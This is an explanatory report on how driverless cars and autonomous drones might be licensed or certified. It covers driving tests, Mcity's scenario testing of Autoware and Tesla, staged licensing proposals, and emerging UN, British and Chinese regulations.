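Koopman thinks a road test covers only half of what a license requires. In *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric* (2020) and an earlier essay, he points out that a 12-year-old who drives superbly cannot get even a learner's permit. The other half is "being 16", because age stands in for abilities that examiners do not measure, such as noticing that something is wrong, becoming more cautious in unpredictable situations, improvising, and understanding consequences. Age is an imperfect sign of maturity, but society has long experience with 16-year-olds and none with software designed in the last few months. Koopman adds that machine learning is notoriously bad at recognizing when a situation is unfamiliar.

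He argues that a road test can prove a car unsafe but cannot prove it safe. Before issuing even a learner's permit, he would want evidence of rigorous engineering, which he treats as the machine's equivalent of a human applicant being 16. Aircraft makers engineer a new design carefully, then use flight tests to check that the engineering worked. He would give road tests the same supporting role for cars.

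His objection shows that passing a test doesn't prove good judgment, but it doesn't show that a car needs anything like human maturity to be safe. Sixteen-year-olds set a low standard, and Waymo's cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, although nobody has measured the cars' judgment. Rigorous engineering, like a driver's age, is only indirect evidence of how a driver will behave. Crash statistics show roughly how risk varies with age, but nobody has comparable figures for how well a rigorous process predicts a car's behavior in a strange situation.

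*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) suggests that authorities start with what the human license assesses and work out how to assess each item in software. They would then list the abilities the license assumes without checking, including physical capabilities and maturity or life experience. Such a list would include recognizing a flooded road. But no one has ever had to write down everything an ordinary driver can do, so the list would probably have gaps, as lists of hazards do.

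### Qualifying a pilot

Pilot examinations test judgment directly, so they may seem a better model. *To Certify or Qualify* (Krueger, 2025) contrasts aviation's two kinds of approval. Authorities certify an aircraft after testing it in every environment where it might operate, and they expect its operators to stay within its limits. A major alteration requires new approval. Examiners qualify a pilot by testing judgment and crew management in a sample of the infinitely many possible scenarios. They repeat the tests every year because they have no objective way of knowing whether the pilot has changed.

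An autonomous aircraft combines the machine and the pilot, so certification would have to cover decisions that authorities now leave to a qualified person. The Maryland dissertation calls the qualification of military pilots "largely a trust process". A commanding officer who qualifies a pilot trusts that person's decisions in abnormal conditions. Engineers who review a naval aircraft assume that a qualified pilot will fly it.

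The dissertation breaks the pilot's task down into basic requirements and specifies an envelope within which the system may act on its own, instead of trying to earn the machine the same trust as a pilot. Developers then follow a protocol to ensure that the vehicle stays inside the envelope. The dissertation also uses simulation to measure when failing sensors no longer give the system enough information for sound decisions. This approach is closer to an assurance case than to an examination, because the confidence comes from a written specification and reasons to believe that the vehicle will meet it.

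Cummings wrote a 2018 work on adapting human licensing examinations to certify autonomous systems. The National Academies' *Human-Automation Interaction Considerations for Unmanned Aerial System Integration* (2018) includes a figure, adapted from that work, that compares the strengths of computers with those of human information processing. Electronic Design reports that she judges whether a machine could take over a task by considering whether the task requires skills, rules, knowledge or expertise. Cummings (2018), in *Informing Autonomous System Design*, relates these kinds of reasoning to uncertainty. Parallel parking is mostly a skill and stopping at a red light follows a rule, so an examiner can check both in minutes. Unfamiliar situations require knowledge and expertise, but a short test contains few such situations.

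### The Mcity tests

Mcity, a center that runs a mock town in Ann Arbor with traffic lights and roundabouts, has designed one of the most detailed examinations for driverless cars. Michigan Engineering's *First demonstration of Mcity's test concept for highly automated vehicles* (2021) reports that Mcity had a library of 50 common situations that lead to crashes, though its director at the time, Huei Peng, did not want every vehicle tested on all of them. Henry Liu, the current director, wants a national test. In Krisher's *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test like humans* (2024), he says it should include an unprotected left turn, a stop sign and a small pedestrian crossing the road, but he concedes that no test could prevent every crash.

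Liu and his colleague Greg McGuire describe a two-part program in The Hill's *Autonomous vehicles should have to pass a driver's test*. The Driver's Licensing Test has roughly 50 tests and hundreds of scenarios. The Driving Intelligence Test tests the software on a wide range of the most dangerous scenarios. They say several commercial systems have taken the licensing test, which revealed "several behavior deficiencies" that required software changes. They name no companies and give no numbers, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the deficiencies were.

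Mcity has published much more about Autoware, an open-source driving system. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out the method in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, where the licensing test has a new name, the Behavioral Competency Test. It covers known situations, while the Driving Intelligence Test is used to find dangers that nobody has listed. Neither test requires examiners to know how the car's software works.

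The licensing test varies each situation systematically. For a car cutting in, the researchers took 11,701 real examples from recorded traffic and calculated how hard the test car would have to brake for each combination of distance and relative speed. They compared this with how hard human drivers brake, sorted the combinations by risk, and left out those that no recorded driver could have managed. Each selected case runs three times, and a collision in any run fails the whole test.

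In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that Autoware passed 6 of 14 competencies in simulation. It never hit anyone crossing at a crosswalk, but it had a collision in 79% of runs when the person crossed elsewhere. An examiner who saw a teenager stop for a pedestrian at a crosswalk would hardly think to check whether the teenager would also stop for one in the middle of the block. The two sets of cases may not have been equally hard, but Autoware clearly had the first ability without the second. The researchers gave the software the true position of everyone around it, so perception errors did not cause these collisions, and the results leave out any mistakes that perception would have added.

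In the Driving Intelligence Test, Autoware drove about 3,500 simulated laps in traffic with dangerous maneuvers added, and the researchers corrected the crash rate for the added danger. The corrected rate was about one crash every 330 miles, compared with one every 330,000 miles for human drivers in Michigan.

The laps also exposed a fault that a fixed list of scenarios would probably have missed. When another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular position relative to Autoware's car, Autoware tried to change its path and got stuck. Its developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it. In another case, Autoware stopped in the middle of an intersection because it predicted that a car facing a red light would drive straight through. The software's manual already listed this limitation, so a reviewer could have found it without running any laps. This supports Koopman's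 view that examiners should look at the engineering as well as the driving.

### How much a pass is worth

Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of its Full Self-Driving software on Mcity's track. In five cases a dummy car turned left across the Tesla's path, and in another five a dummy child crossed the road away from a crosswalk. The Tesla passed all ten. The researchers meant this only as a demonstration of the method, and ten passes are weak evidence, since a car that failed one such case in ten would still have a 35% chance of passing them all.

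The table shows how likely an examination is to catch a flaw, assuming the items are independent and equally hard. The Tesla demonstration corresponds to 10 items, one run of each test in Mcity's library to 50, and all the runs in Autoware's competency test to 2,349.

| How often the car fails an item | 10 items | 50 items | 2,349 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 65% | 99.5% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 39% | almost 100% |
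| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 5% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 21% |

(Autoware's runs included three of each case, so they were not really independent, and the last column is too optimistic.)

Even a modest examination will therefore almost certainly expose a car that fails one item in ten. Finding the problem in a test does less harm than discovering it on public streets, which is the strongest reason to require one. But a test can easily miss a rarer flaw, and no number of items will reveal a flaw that appears only in situations the examiners left out. Liu and colleagues chose their 14 competencies to cover crash types that make up 63.3% of reported crashes in the surrounding county, which leaves out more than a third of those crashes.

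An examination can also provide independent evidence. During the track tests, the researchers attached only a positioning device to the Tesla and needed no data from the manufacturer. Such results could support subclaims in an assurance case, such as the claim that the car brakes in time for a child. They can't be used as a crash rate, because the competency test deliberately includes far more high-risk cases than ordinary traffic does.

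### One driver in thousands of cars

Unlike a human driver's license, a license for driving software covers every car that runs it. Suppose that one in 100 candidates who pass has a dangerous blind spot that the test missed. Among 4,488 licensed people, about 45 would have one, and probably not the same one. In a fleet of 4,488 identical cars, there is a 99% chance that none has a blind spot and a 1% chance that they all do. The expected number is the same, but only an authority that licenses people can rely on that average. If the software's blind spot concerns flooded roads, one storm could endanger the whole fleet at once.

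A large fleet also exposes rare flaws. Someone who drives an hour a day at 30 miles per hour covers about 660,000 miles in 60 years, so a flaw that causes trouble once every 10 million miles would probably never affect that person. The same flaw would have caused trouble about 27 times in the 271 million miles Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026. The risk per mile is the same in both cases, but people may well judge a fleet as they would a human driver, who would lose their license long before repeating one mistake 27 times.

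Shared software has advantages too. When the public discovers a flaw in one car, it can be corrected in all of them, while an authority has to find 45 dangerous human drivers one at a time. Tests can also be much longer. CIO explains that Sivak and Schoettle would test each new model instead of each car, so the cost of a test lasting weeks would be spread over thousands of vehicles.

But a software update may turn the car into a different driver. Krueger's comparison is useful here because a developer knows exactly when the software changed, while examiners cannot know exactly when a pilot has changed. However, the developer may not know how the update affects the car's driving. The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI), which includes Mcity, recommends that software updates, new sensors and retraining each trigger an analysis of the change and a new test. In its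 advice to the US Department of Transportation, UMTRI (2025) describes the competency test as a "behavioral floor analogous to human licensing" and wants it to complement rather than replace existing engineering standards.

Simulation makes frequent retesting feasible, but it still takes time and computing power. Autoware's laps took about 936 hours, or more than five weeks, on several cloud servers. A company that updated its software weekly would need more servers, a shorter test or, as with road mileage, a separate reason to believe an update was harmless.

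### Earning trust and showing safety

Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026) argue in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (*Science Robotics*) that familiar routines such as driving exams may build more trust in autonomous systems than technical checklists do. This is plausible because most adults have taken a driving test, and they can understand that a car stopped for a dummy child without knowing anything about failure rates. Liu and McGuire similarly hope that a recognized test would raise trust. They cite a survey in which only 13% of American drivers would trust riding in a self-driving vehicle, despite Waymo's good record.

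However, passing a test can earn a machine trust without showing much about its safety. A safe car and a car with a rare, deadly flaw could both pass the same exam, and the public would then trust them equally. People also know what a license means for a human driver, and they may assume that a licensed machine has the same abilities, including those the exam doesn't test.

A car could have earned the Technical University of Munich's symbolic "Autonomous Driver Licence" without showing that it could drive on unfamiliar roads. TUM's *The ultimate challenge for autonomous driving* invited developers to drive a route through real traffic, from country roads to the center of Munich, during a 2025 trade fair. Successful participants would receive the license at a publicity ceremony. Real traffic made the drive challenging, but the organizers supplied a comprehensive data set of the entire route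 beforehand. Completing the drive would have shown only that a car could handle, on one occasion, a route its developers had been able to study.

Authorities could keep an exam's public appeal and be honest about its limits by publishing failures as well as passes, and by stating on the license which software version was tested and in what conditions. Readers of Autoware's results would learn that it stopped for people at crosswalks but often hit them elsewhere. That is easier to understand than a crash rate and more useful than knowing only that the system is licensed.

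## Can a license be granted in stages as evidence grows?

With a staged license, the authority can grant a system limited freedom at first and more as evidence comes in, instead of making a single decision after an examination. Four detailed proposals develop this idea or supply a procedure for it, and they differ mainly in what must happen before the authority grants more freedom.

### Licensing a drone one condition at a time

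Tate and colleagues, who worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), call their version "evidence-based licensure". It responds to four problems that a Pentagon working group had identified in testing autonomous systems:

- There are too many possible situations to test.
- The surroundings are unpredictable.
- Parts of a system can interact to produce behavior that nobody designed.
- People and machines that work together have to understand each other.

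Tate and colleagues would therefore license a system only for specified missions in specified environments.

Their main example is a reconnaissance drone that plans its own flight path to a target. During development, wind turns out to be the greatest difficulty. It pushes the drone off its path and makes the drone's estimates of its own speed less accurate. Over open ground this does little harm, but near trees, buildings or utility poles it leads to collisions. The authority could then license the drone in this order:

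| Stage | Wind | Terrain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light | Flat |
| 2 | Either heavier wind over flat terrain, or light wind over obstructed terrain | |
| 3 | Any | Any |

The military could start using a system as soon as a narrow license was useful enough. For instance, a surveillance drone intended for all weather, day and night, might first be licensed only for calm, clear days, and those flights would provide evidence for a wider license. Tate and colleagues give no number for how dependable the drone must be at each stage. They expect developers, testers and users to "know when they see it", which could easily lead to wishful thinking.

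### Scoring behavior with normative oracles

Much of the evidence would come from "normative oracles". A normative oracle compares a system's behavior with an independent standard, like the oracle in Rushby's example that decides whether software has passed a test. It consists of a description of good and bad behavior, a method of comparing the system's behavior with that description, and a way of expressing the result, which Tate and colleagues liken to an answer key, a grader and a score. The oracle can work without specifying the best action in advance. For example, if a vehicle gets stuck on rough ground, it is easy to see that its path was bad, even though a good path may be hard to choose.

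Tate and colleagues describe three levels of oracles for a driverless car. The top level contains requirements that are easy to state, such as obeying traffic laws and avoiding crashes. The bottom level contains technical checks, such as whether a circuit's voltage is in range. The middle level covers good driving, such as whether the car hesitates too long at a stop sign or brakes uncomfortably hard. Tate and colleagues expect this middle level to be the most useful for licensing and the hardest to write down, and some of it may depend on expert opinion. If nobody foresaw a hazard, the middle level may have no oracle for it, and the first warning may be a crash.

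Scoring only outcomes would also reward luck. Tate (2019), in *Assured Dependability for Autonomous Systems*, gives the example of a vehicle that must not hit trees. If it hits one, it may have failed to see the tree, recognize it, understand that it is solid, or plan a way around it. It may also have chosen to hit the tree to avoid something worse. Testers need instruments inside the software to tell these cases apart. If they can show that the vehicle avoids trees for the right reasons, they have some basis for trusting it where it hasn't been tested. Such evidence would be very valuable in an unpredictable environment, but it is hard to get from learned software, whose inner workings are opaque.

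Developers would record the scores from the start of development, so the authority could see their history as well as the final result. Tate and colleagues would count proofs about the design, steadily improving scores and successful repairs as evidence. A repair that works and causes no new problems suggests that the developers understand why the system behaves as it does. Tate and colleagues also value an acceptable response to an unexpected situation more highly than success on a planned mission. A handful of such responses is encouraging but proves little, as with the Tesla's ten passes on Mcity's track.

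### Approving cars as drugs are approved

The philosophers Alex London and David Danks think regulators should treat driverless cars less like other cars and more like new drugs. In *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, London and Danks (2018) first argue that ordinary performance standards will not work:

1. A performance standard sets a result that a machine must achieve in a specified context.
2. In a conventional car, the driver makes sure that the context is suitable. With cruise control, for example, the driver judges whether traffic allows a constant speed.
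3. An autonomous car has to identify the context itself, often in places where nobody can list the possible contexts in advance.
4. Regulators therefore lack the specified context that a performance standard requires.

A set of standards can still be useful even though, as this argument shows, it will be incomplete. Mcity's examiners could specify how a car should respond to someone crossing the street, and Autoware's failures in that test were informative.

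London and Danks see a similar kind of ignorance in medicine. A new drug enters a complicated environment, and nobody knows exactly when or why it works. Regulators deal with this by allowing its use in stages. Rea (2017), in *Model Driverless Car Regulations After Drug Approval Process, AI Ethics Experts Argue*, describes an earlier version of the proposal for cars, which moves from simulation to drives with trained human "co-pilots" and then to monitored testing under permits. Combined with the 2018 paper, it gives this comparison:

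| Drug | Vehicle | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Preclinical research | Early-phase testing in simulation and on closed tracks | Find where the system fails and define where it might be usable |
| Limited trials in people | Transitional testing on real streets under close supervision, starting in easy conditions | Check performance in the expected contexts and discover others |
| Prescription by doctors, with monitoring | Confirmatory testing in everyday conditions, at first supervised by engineers | Measure reliability over a longer period |

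In the transitional phase, testers would deliberately take the car into particular conditions. London and Danks consider a claim of two million accident-free miles "relatively uninformative" because it does not specify the driving conditions. The phase would end when the developer and the agency agree that the car can operate independently in a designated setting.

Before approving a drug, regulators usually want trials that compare patients who received it with similar patients who did not. None of the three vehicle phases includes a comparison group, which is an important part of drug approval. The agency would have to compare the cars with human drivers on similar roads, and the Waymo studies show how much the result can depend on which human crash rate is used.

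Drug trials also miss rare harms, so monitoring continues after approval. By the rule that requires 300 million clean miles for cars, a trial in which none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect gives 95% confidence only that it affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. But pedestrians, unlike trial patients, have not agreed to take part. London and Danks accept this objection and reply that some learning on public roads is unavoidable, and that an agency with the power to stop it is better than the current system.

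### Dynamic certification

Danks later developed the three phases further with a group of engineers. Their paper, *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022), proposes that a certificate should list permitted pairs of a use and a context. A drone permitted to deliver packages in a suburb would need separate permission to deliver them in a city. If supervised flights reveal a problem, the designers can return to the early phase and change either the drone or the places where it may fly.

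They illustrate the method with a drone and a ground robot that deliver packages in the same area. The drone must land on the spot if it loses its wireless connection, and the danger is that it will land on the robot. The model represents the area as a grid of intersections. At each step the drone loses its connection with probability *p*₁, and once grounded it regains the connection with probability *p*₂. The requirement in logical notation is:

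¬Crash U Goal

This means the drone must not crash before it reaches its goal. A program then finds the drone's best strategy for each combination of *p*₁ and *p*₂, and that strategy's probability of success. Engineers call this model a parametric Markov decision process because some probabilities are left open (parametric) and the chances at each step depend only on the current state (Markov).

A simpler calculation shows how such a model turns an acceptable risk into a condition on a license. Suppose the drone crosses five intersections, and the robot is at any one of them 5% of the time. If we ignore the time the drone spends on the ground, the probability of an incident is:

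1 − (1 − 0.05*p*₁)⁵ ≈ 0.25*p*₁

An authority that accepts a 1% risk can therefore allow the drone to fly wherever *p*₁ is at most about 4%. Inspectors can check this by measuring how often the signal fails. The drone might be allowed to fly in a suburb but not in a city center with concrete buildings.

In the full example, Bakirtzis and colleagues first assume that *p*₁ and *p*₂ are equal and find that the drone succeeds at least 93% of the time. If later tests showed that the two probabilities differ, the designers would recalculate and might restrict the drone to places where *p*₁ is no higher than 0.15. To fly in a city, the drone could need a better radio or more signal towers. It could also land only on rooftops, where it cannot hit the robot. The mission would then succeed whatever *p*₁ and *p*₂ are, but the drone might wait so long for the robot to move that its battery became a problem.

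The example is only meant to show the method, and a 93% success rate would be far too low for a real delivery service. The model can calculate the risk, but people still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. The model also includes only the hazards its designers thought to add. It covers a drone landing on a robot but not on a child, so the designers would depend on testing to reveal any hazards they had left out.

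### A safety case defended in public

The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, in *Developing Danger*, would make the developer responsible for explaining what level of safety is reasonable and why its product achieves it. His procedure has seven steps:

1. The developer documents its design, its testing and its plans for monitoring the product.
2. It publishes this material as a safety case.
3. The agency and any interested members of the public comment.
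4. The developer answers the comments publicly.
5. The agency decides whether the safety case is reasonable.
6. The developer certifies that the product conforms to the case.
7. The developer sells the product.

Smith thinks the argument for licensing is strongest when a failure could seriously and irreversibly harm people who do not use the product, in ways that money cannot compensate for. Driverless cars clearly meet this description. He wants the procedure to be flexible enough for companies to make unusual arguments and for regulators to change their view of what is reasonable.

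These steps describe a single approval. The license would be staged if the safety case covered a narrow first release and the developer had to defend a new version of the case before each expansion. Smith's procedure allows for this, because a safety case can include what the developer will do as it learns from the product's use.

Public comment also addresses Rushby's worry that the people who write a safety case want it to succeed. A rival engineer or a firefighter might notice a defeater that the developer and the agency both missed. However, outsiders can challenge only what the developer publishes. London and Danks would instead let the agency demand all design and testing data while keeping trade secrets confidential. An authority could require a public argument and also inspect the underlying data itself.

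### Is this an alternative to an assurance case?

Staged licensing relies on an assurance case and can't replace one. Tate and colleagues build the license from "dependability cases", which are assurance cases that may concern reliability or security as well as safety. Smith explicitly requires a safety case, and Bakirtzis and colleagues name assurance cases as another way to carry out dynamic certification. London and Danks do not use the term, but the agency in their proposal has to judge whether the developer's assumptions about the environment are adequate. Test results alone cannot settle this, because the tests may rest on the same assumptions.

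Unlike a written argument alone, a staged license limits how many people are exposed at first if the argument is wrong. Each stage also produces evidence from real use, and the authority can restrict the license if that evidence is unfavorable.

### From an easy setting to a harder one

The most serious objection to staged licensing is that safe operation in easy conditions may be weak evidence of safety in harder ones. The IDA drone's collisions, for example, come from wind and obstacles together, but neither of the middle licenses allows both. The drone could make a thousand safe flights in strong wind over open ground, and another thousand among trees in light wind, without ever flying among trees in strong wind.

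Those flights could still help if the engineers used them to make a prediction. Suppose the wind pushed the drone up to three meters off its path over open ground, and the drone normally passed two meters from trees. The engineers could foresee collisions and require more clearance before anyone flew near trees in that wind. But this assumes that wind behaves the same way near trees and buildings as it does in the open, and it may swirl and gust there instead. A reviewer could raise this as a defeater if the engineers had written the argument down, but couldn't see the assumption in a count of 2,000 safe flights.

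The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of conditions. Five conditions that can each be easy or hard, such as darkness, rain, fast roads, crowds and roadworks, give 32 combinations. A license that starts with everything easy and then allows only one hard condition at a time covers only six of them.

The method that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues used to give winter driving partial credit in summer is little help for staged licensing. It requires good reason to think the new setting is no more dangerous than the old one, but the next stage usually involves a harder setting. Assessors would then need an argument about how much harder it is, which the method does not provide.

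London and Danks have a better reply, which is to test the system under supervision in the harder setting before widening the license. The evidence then comes from the setting that the wider license would cover. But supervised trials are short, so they mostly reveal common failures, and the authority still has to rely on argument for rare ones. Bootstrapping could set the length of each stage, but it also depends on assessors' initial confidence.

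A system with a narrow license also has to stay within the conditions the license covers. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving a system's operating limits from data and giving a warning before the system leaves them. This could help enforce the current stage, but it is not evidence that the system would be safe in the next one.

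### When the system changes

Doctors can learn about a drug for years after its trial because its active ingredient stays the same, but a driverless car's software may change many times in that period. London and Danks partly answer this objection by asking regulators to approve an "ensemble", which includes the hardware, the software and the developer's assumptions about where the vehicle will operate. Under their proposal, a truck that carries packages between a freight terminal and a few depots becomes a different ensemble and needs a new evaluation if the company starts sending it to any address in the city, even if no code has changed.

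However, this answer adds to the burden, because every software update also creates a new ensemble. Tate and colleagues describe a "double effort", in which engineers make a change and then license the changed design again, possibly with different limits. Tate and colleagues hope to reduce this work by certifying components separately and reusing the certificates of unchanged components.

Combining such certificates is difficult. Suppose one certified component finds a drone's position and another plans routes along main roads while avoiding fixed obstacles. The drone may still hit a moving car even if both components work as certified. Engineers must therefore record what each component needs from the others. In one of Tate and colleagues' examples, the software that locates stop signs needs a detector that finds 99.999% of them at 40 meters. The detector achieves this at 50 meters, so it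 meets the requirement. If an update reduced its range to 30 meters, the engineers would know which argument had failed. However, engineers cannot write such a simple requirement for every interaction in traffic.

Some systems continue to learn, so they change without an update. After its brakes overheat, an aircraft might learn to brake more gently and use more of the runway. That could be sensible, but a license that assumed short landings would no longer be justified. An enemy could also use harmless encounters to train a military system to behave in a way that the enemy could exploit later. Tate and colleagues would retest such systems periodically, or whenever a runtime monitor detected that their decisions were drifting from the standard. If the new tests supported only a narrower license, it might be possible to restore the original software.

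Smith (2019) argues in *The Trustworthy Automated Driving Company* that companies are the real drivers of automated vehicles, so the public should look beyond the product and ask whether the company deserves its trust. An authority could apply this by licensing a company's process for testing and releasing updates. Waymo's consistently low crash rates at different stages of its program give this approach some support. But a company whose process has a good record can still release a bad update, so the authority would also need the power to restrict the fleet quickly.

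### Can regulators judge the evidence?

*National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026) compares ten American jurisdictions and concludes that permit systems place the greatest demands on an agency's staff and organization. A state vehicle department would have to question a developer's engineers about learned software, and again whenever the developer wanted to expand.

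London and Danks think an agency would become more skilled as it saw evidence from many companies. It could learn which situations cause trouble and build test environments for all developers to use. This is plausible in the long run, but the agency would make its first decisions before it had that experience. They also acknowledge the danger of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees.

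Smith's procedure requires less technical work from the agency because the developer must make the argument and outsiders help criticize it, but the agency must still recognize a bad answer. In Robohub's *Congress’ automated driving bills are both more and less than they seem* (2017), Smith says that Congress could give NHTSA the resources to engage effectively with developers' safety reports.

### What has been tried

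Parts of these proposals have appeared in practice. California issues separate permits for different phases of testing and deployment, and Pennsylvania requires a new application when a developer wants to expand its ODD. Both resemble the phases that London and Danks describe, although neither fully tests their proposal.

Smith thought his idea resembled the safety assessment letters that NHTSA encouraged companies to write in 2016 and 2017, and two bills in Congress that would have required similar reports. Neither bill became law. Companies used the letters to tell the public something about their approach to safety, but the process lacked the step in which an agency decides whether the case is reasonable.

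The IDA proposal would require larger changes to how the military develops systems. Three years after the original report, Tate wrote that existing safety bodies worked much like licensing authorities but were poorly integrated with development and testing. He expected closer integration to be a major cultural and organizational challenge.

Developers of driverless cars already make staged decisions internally. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study of several companies, found that they use test results, benchmarks, safety requirements and engineering judgment to decide whether a system can move to the next stage, with no universal threshold. A public authority would probably need judgment too, but it could require the company to state beforehand what results would stop an expansion.

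*Safe-SDL* (2026) also proposes staged autonomy for automated laboratories, with explicit criteria for advancement and an automatic return to a lower level after a safety event. An automatic rule is valuable because a company that has just expanded its service has strong reasons to explain away a bad result.

*Trust Before Autonomy* (2026) sets out five levels for AI agents that analyze satellite images during disasters, from looking up images to acting without human approval. It reports that no agent had formally passed even the first gate, which requires an agent to succeed repeatedly on the same task and to decline to answer when there is no suitable image. The agents may be capable of passing, but no existing benchmark measured both abilities.

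## What do regulators actually require of driverless vehicles?

No regulator has adopted any of these proposals in full, but safety cases are becoming a common legal requirement. In 2026, California, the United Nations and China each issued rules for driverless vehicles that require a safety case supported by tests. Regulators differ more over who checks the safety case and whether anyone checks it before the vehicles carry the public.

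Much of the difference comes from two older ways of regulating cars. Under type approval, which European countries use, an authority examines a vehicle's design before the manufacturer can sell the vehicle. Under self-certification, the American system, the manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet federal standards, and the government acts only if it later finds a violation or a defect.

| | Argument | Tests | Permission | After release | In force |
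|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Safety case | Simulation, track and road | Type approval by a national authority | Reports on incidents and overall performance | About January 30, 2027 |
| Great Britain | Must show safety at least equal to careful and competent drivers | Details undecided | Authorization of the vehicle, plus an operator's license if nobody aboard is in charge | Monitoring, details undecided | Not yet in full |
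| China | Safety case | Simulation, track and road | Government approval | Safety management throughout the vehicle's life | July 1, 2027 |
| US federal government | None required | None of automated driving | Self-certification only | Crash reports, investigations, recalls | Now |
| California | Safety case | For cars, 50,000 miles at each of two stages | A permit for each stage | Police notices, restrictions, suspension | Now |

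### The UN regulation

On June 24, 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules with the same technical requirements. Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval and recognize one another's approvals. The other is a Global Technical Regulation (GTR) under a 1998 agreement to which the United States is a party. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country in that agreement should start incorporating some or all of the GTR into national law. A country that decides it cannot do so must explain why in writing.

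*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month. But a formal notice dated July 30 (United Nations, 2026) gives countries six months to object to Regulation No. 185. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around January 30, 2027.

A manufacturer seeking approval must write a safety case. It must also have an audited safety management system, meaning procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the product's life. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the rules rely more on these two requirements and on monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The regulation therefore differs greatly from an examination like Mcity's, and approval depends heavily on how well the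 authority can judge a safety case.

Tests still supply much of the evidence. Manufacturers must combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. *UN Automated Driving Regulation* (Gardner, 2026) notes that no single method is enough. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a carmakers' trade group, complained that the draft calls for information about the qualifications of individuals who work on the simulation tools but does not specify how much testing is sufficient. An authority may run its own tests to confirm the manufacturer's results, but it does not have to.

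The draft also required an independent review of the safety case, but didn't say whether the reviewer must come from outside the company. Carmakers want the option of using reviewers from a separate part of their own organization. This would protect trade secrets but do little to address Rushby's worry about confirmation bias, because the reviewer's employer would still want the safety case to succeed.

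### What counts as an unreasonable risk?

The regulation requires a vehicle to be free of unreasonable risk and to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by AUTOCRYPT, which sells vehicle security software, describes the goal as preventing "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" deaths and injuries. On this reading, a vehicle can be in a fatal crash without having posed an unreasonable risk if nobody could reasonably have foreseen the situation or no competent driver could have avoided the crash.

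Comparing a driverless car with a human driver covers some unknown unknowns that a test of foreseeability would excuse. Waymo could argue that nobody would reasonably have foreseen the towed pickup in Phoenix, but a careful driver who had never imagined such a thing would probably still have kept clear of it. The foreseeability argument also applies only to the first such collision, because everyone can foresee a second.

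Neither standard sets a numerical threshold. A competent and careful driver is presumably better than average, but the regulation does not specify by how much. Proposed guidance, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, would let manufacturers choose how to make the comparison if they explain their choice. They could use crash data from a suitable group of drivers or a description of how a careful driver behaves, with no presumption that either is better.

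This choice can greatly change the result, as the competing benchmarks for Waymo's cars in San Francisco show. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects to the human standard because nobody can yet measure it, and for now would require only that vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. Consumer Reports (2026), which wants strict regulation, supports the comparison with humans but agrees that it needs objective criteria. Dropping the comparison would do little to solve the measurement problem, since "unreasonable" is at least as hard to measure.

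Carmakers also complain that the draft does not say how many foreseeable scenarios a safety case must cover, which leaves them with "an infinite test space". Public streets do present an endless variety of situations. A fixed list would give manufacturers certainty, but they could ignore any scenario missing from it. The authority instead has to judge whether the manufacturer searched thoroughly for hazards, much as Rushby's reviewers would.

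After approval, manufacturers must promptly notify the authority of critical events, follow up on serious ones and report periodically on broader trends. The draft's reporting thresholds include an injury that needs medical attention and damage that requires a tow. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation says the injury threshold could cover someone who goes to a pharmacy for a bandage. A car that drives into a closed freeway lane without hitting anything would meet neither threshold. Proposed wording in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* could cover such events by making poor performance within the ODD reportable when it presents an unreasonable risk. Vehicles must also carry a data recorder, so investigators don't have to rely entirely on the company's account.

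### Great Britain

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the government authorize vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The draft GTR said that a vehicle "shall comply with traffic rules", but the Act does not require perfect compliance, so British authorities have some room to accept a car that crosses a line to give a cyclist more space.

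The government must also write a statement of safety principles, which it will use to decide whether to authorize a vehicle. The Act requires these principles to aim for vehicles that are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for better road safety in Great Britain overall.

The Act separates responsibility for the vehicle from responsibility for the service. Each authorized vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity", the company responsible for how it drives. A company that runs vehicles with nobody in charge on board needs an operator's license. The distinction is useful because a fleet's safety depends partly on remote staff and maintenance, which can get worse even if the software stays the same.

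Most of the detail in Britain's rules is still missing. The government published *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on its draft safety principles, on June 17, 2026. CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* lists ten principles, and the consultation closed on September 9. In July, Gardner listed the secondary legislation the government still had to develop, including rules on authorization, operator licensing and monitoring in use. He expects the UN regulation to shape the technical requirements. Until those rules exist, manufacturers will know what level of safety Britain wants but not what evidence will be enough to show it.

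### China

China's first mandatory standard for automated driving covers passenger and goods vehicles at Levels 3 and 4. A Level 3 system drives but needs a person ready to take over, while a Level 4 system doesn't need one within its ODD. The standard takes effect on July 1, 2027, and excludes automated parking, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026).

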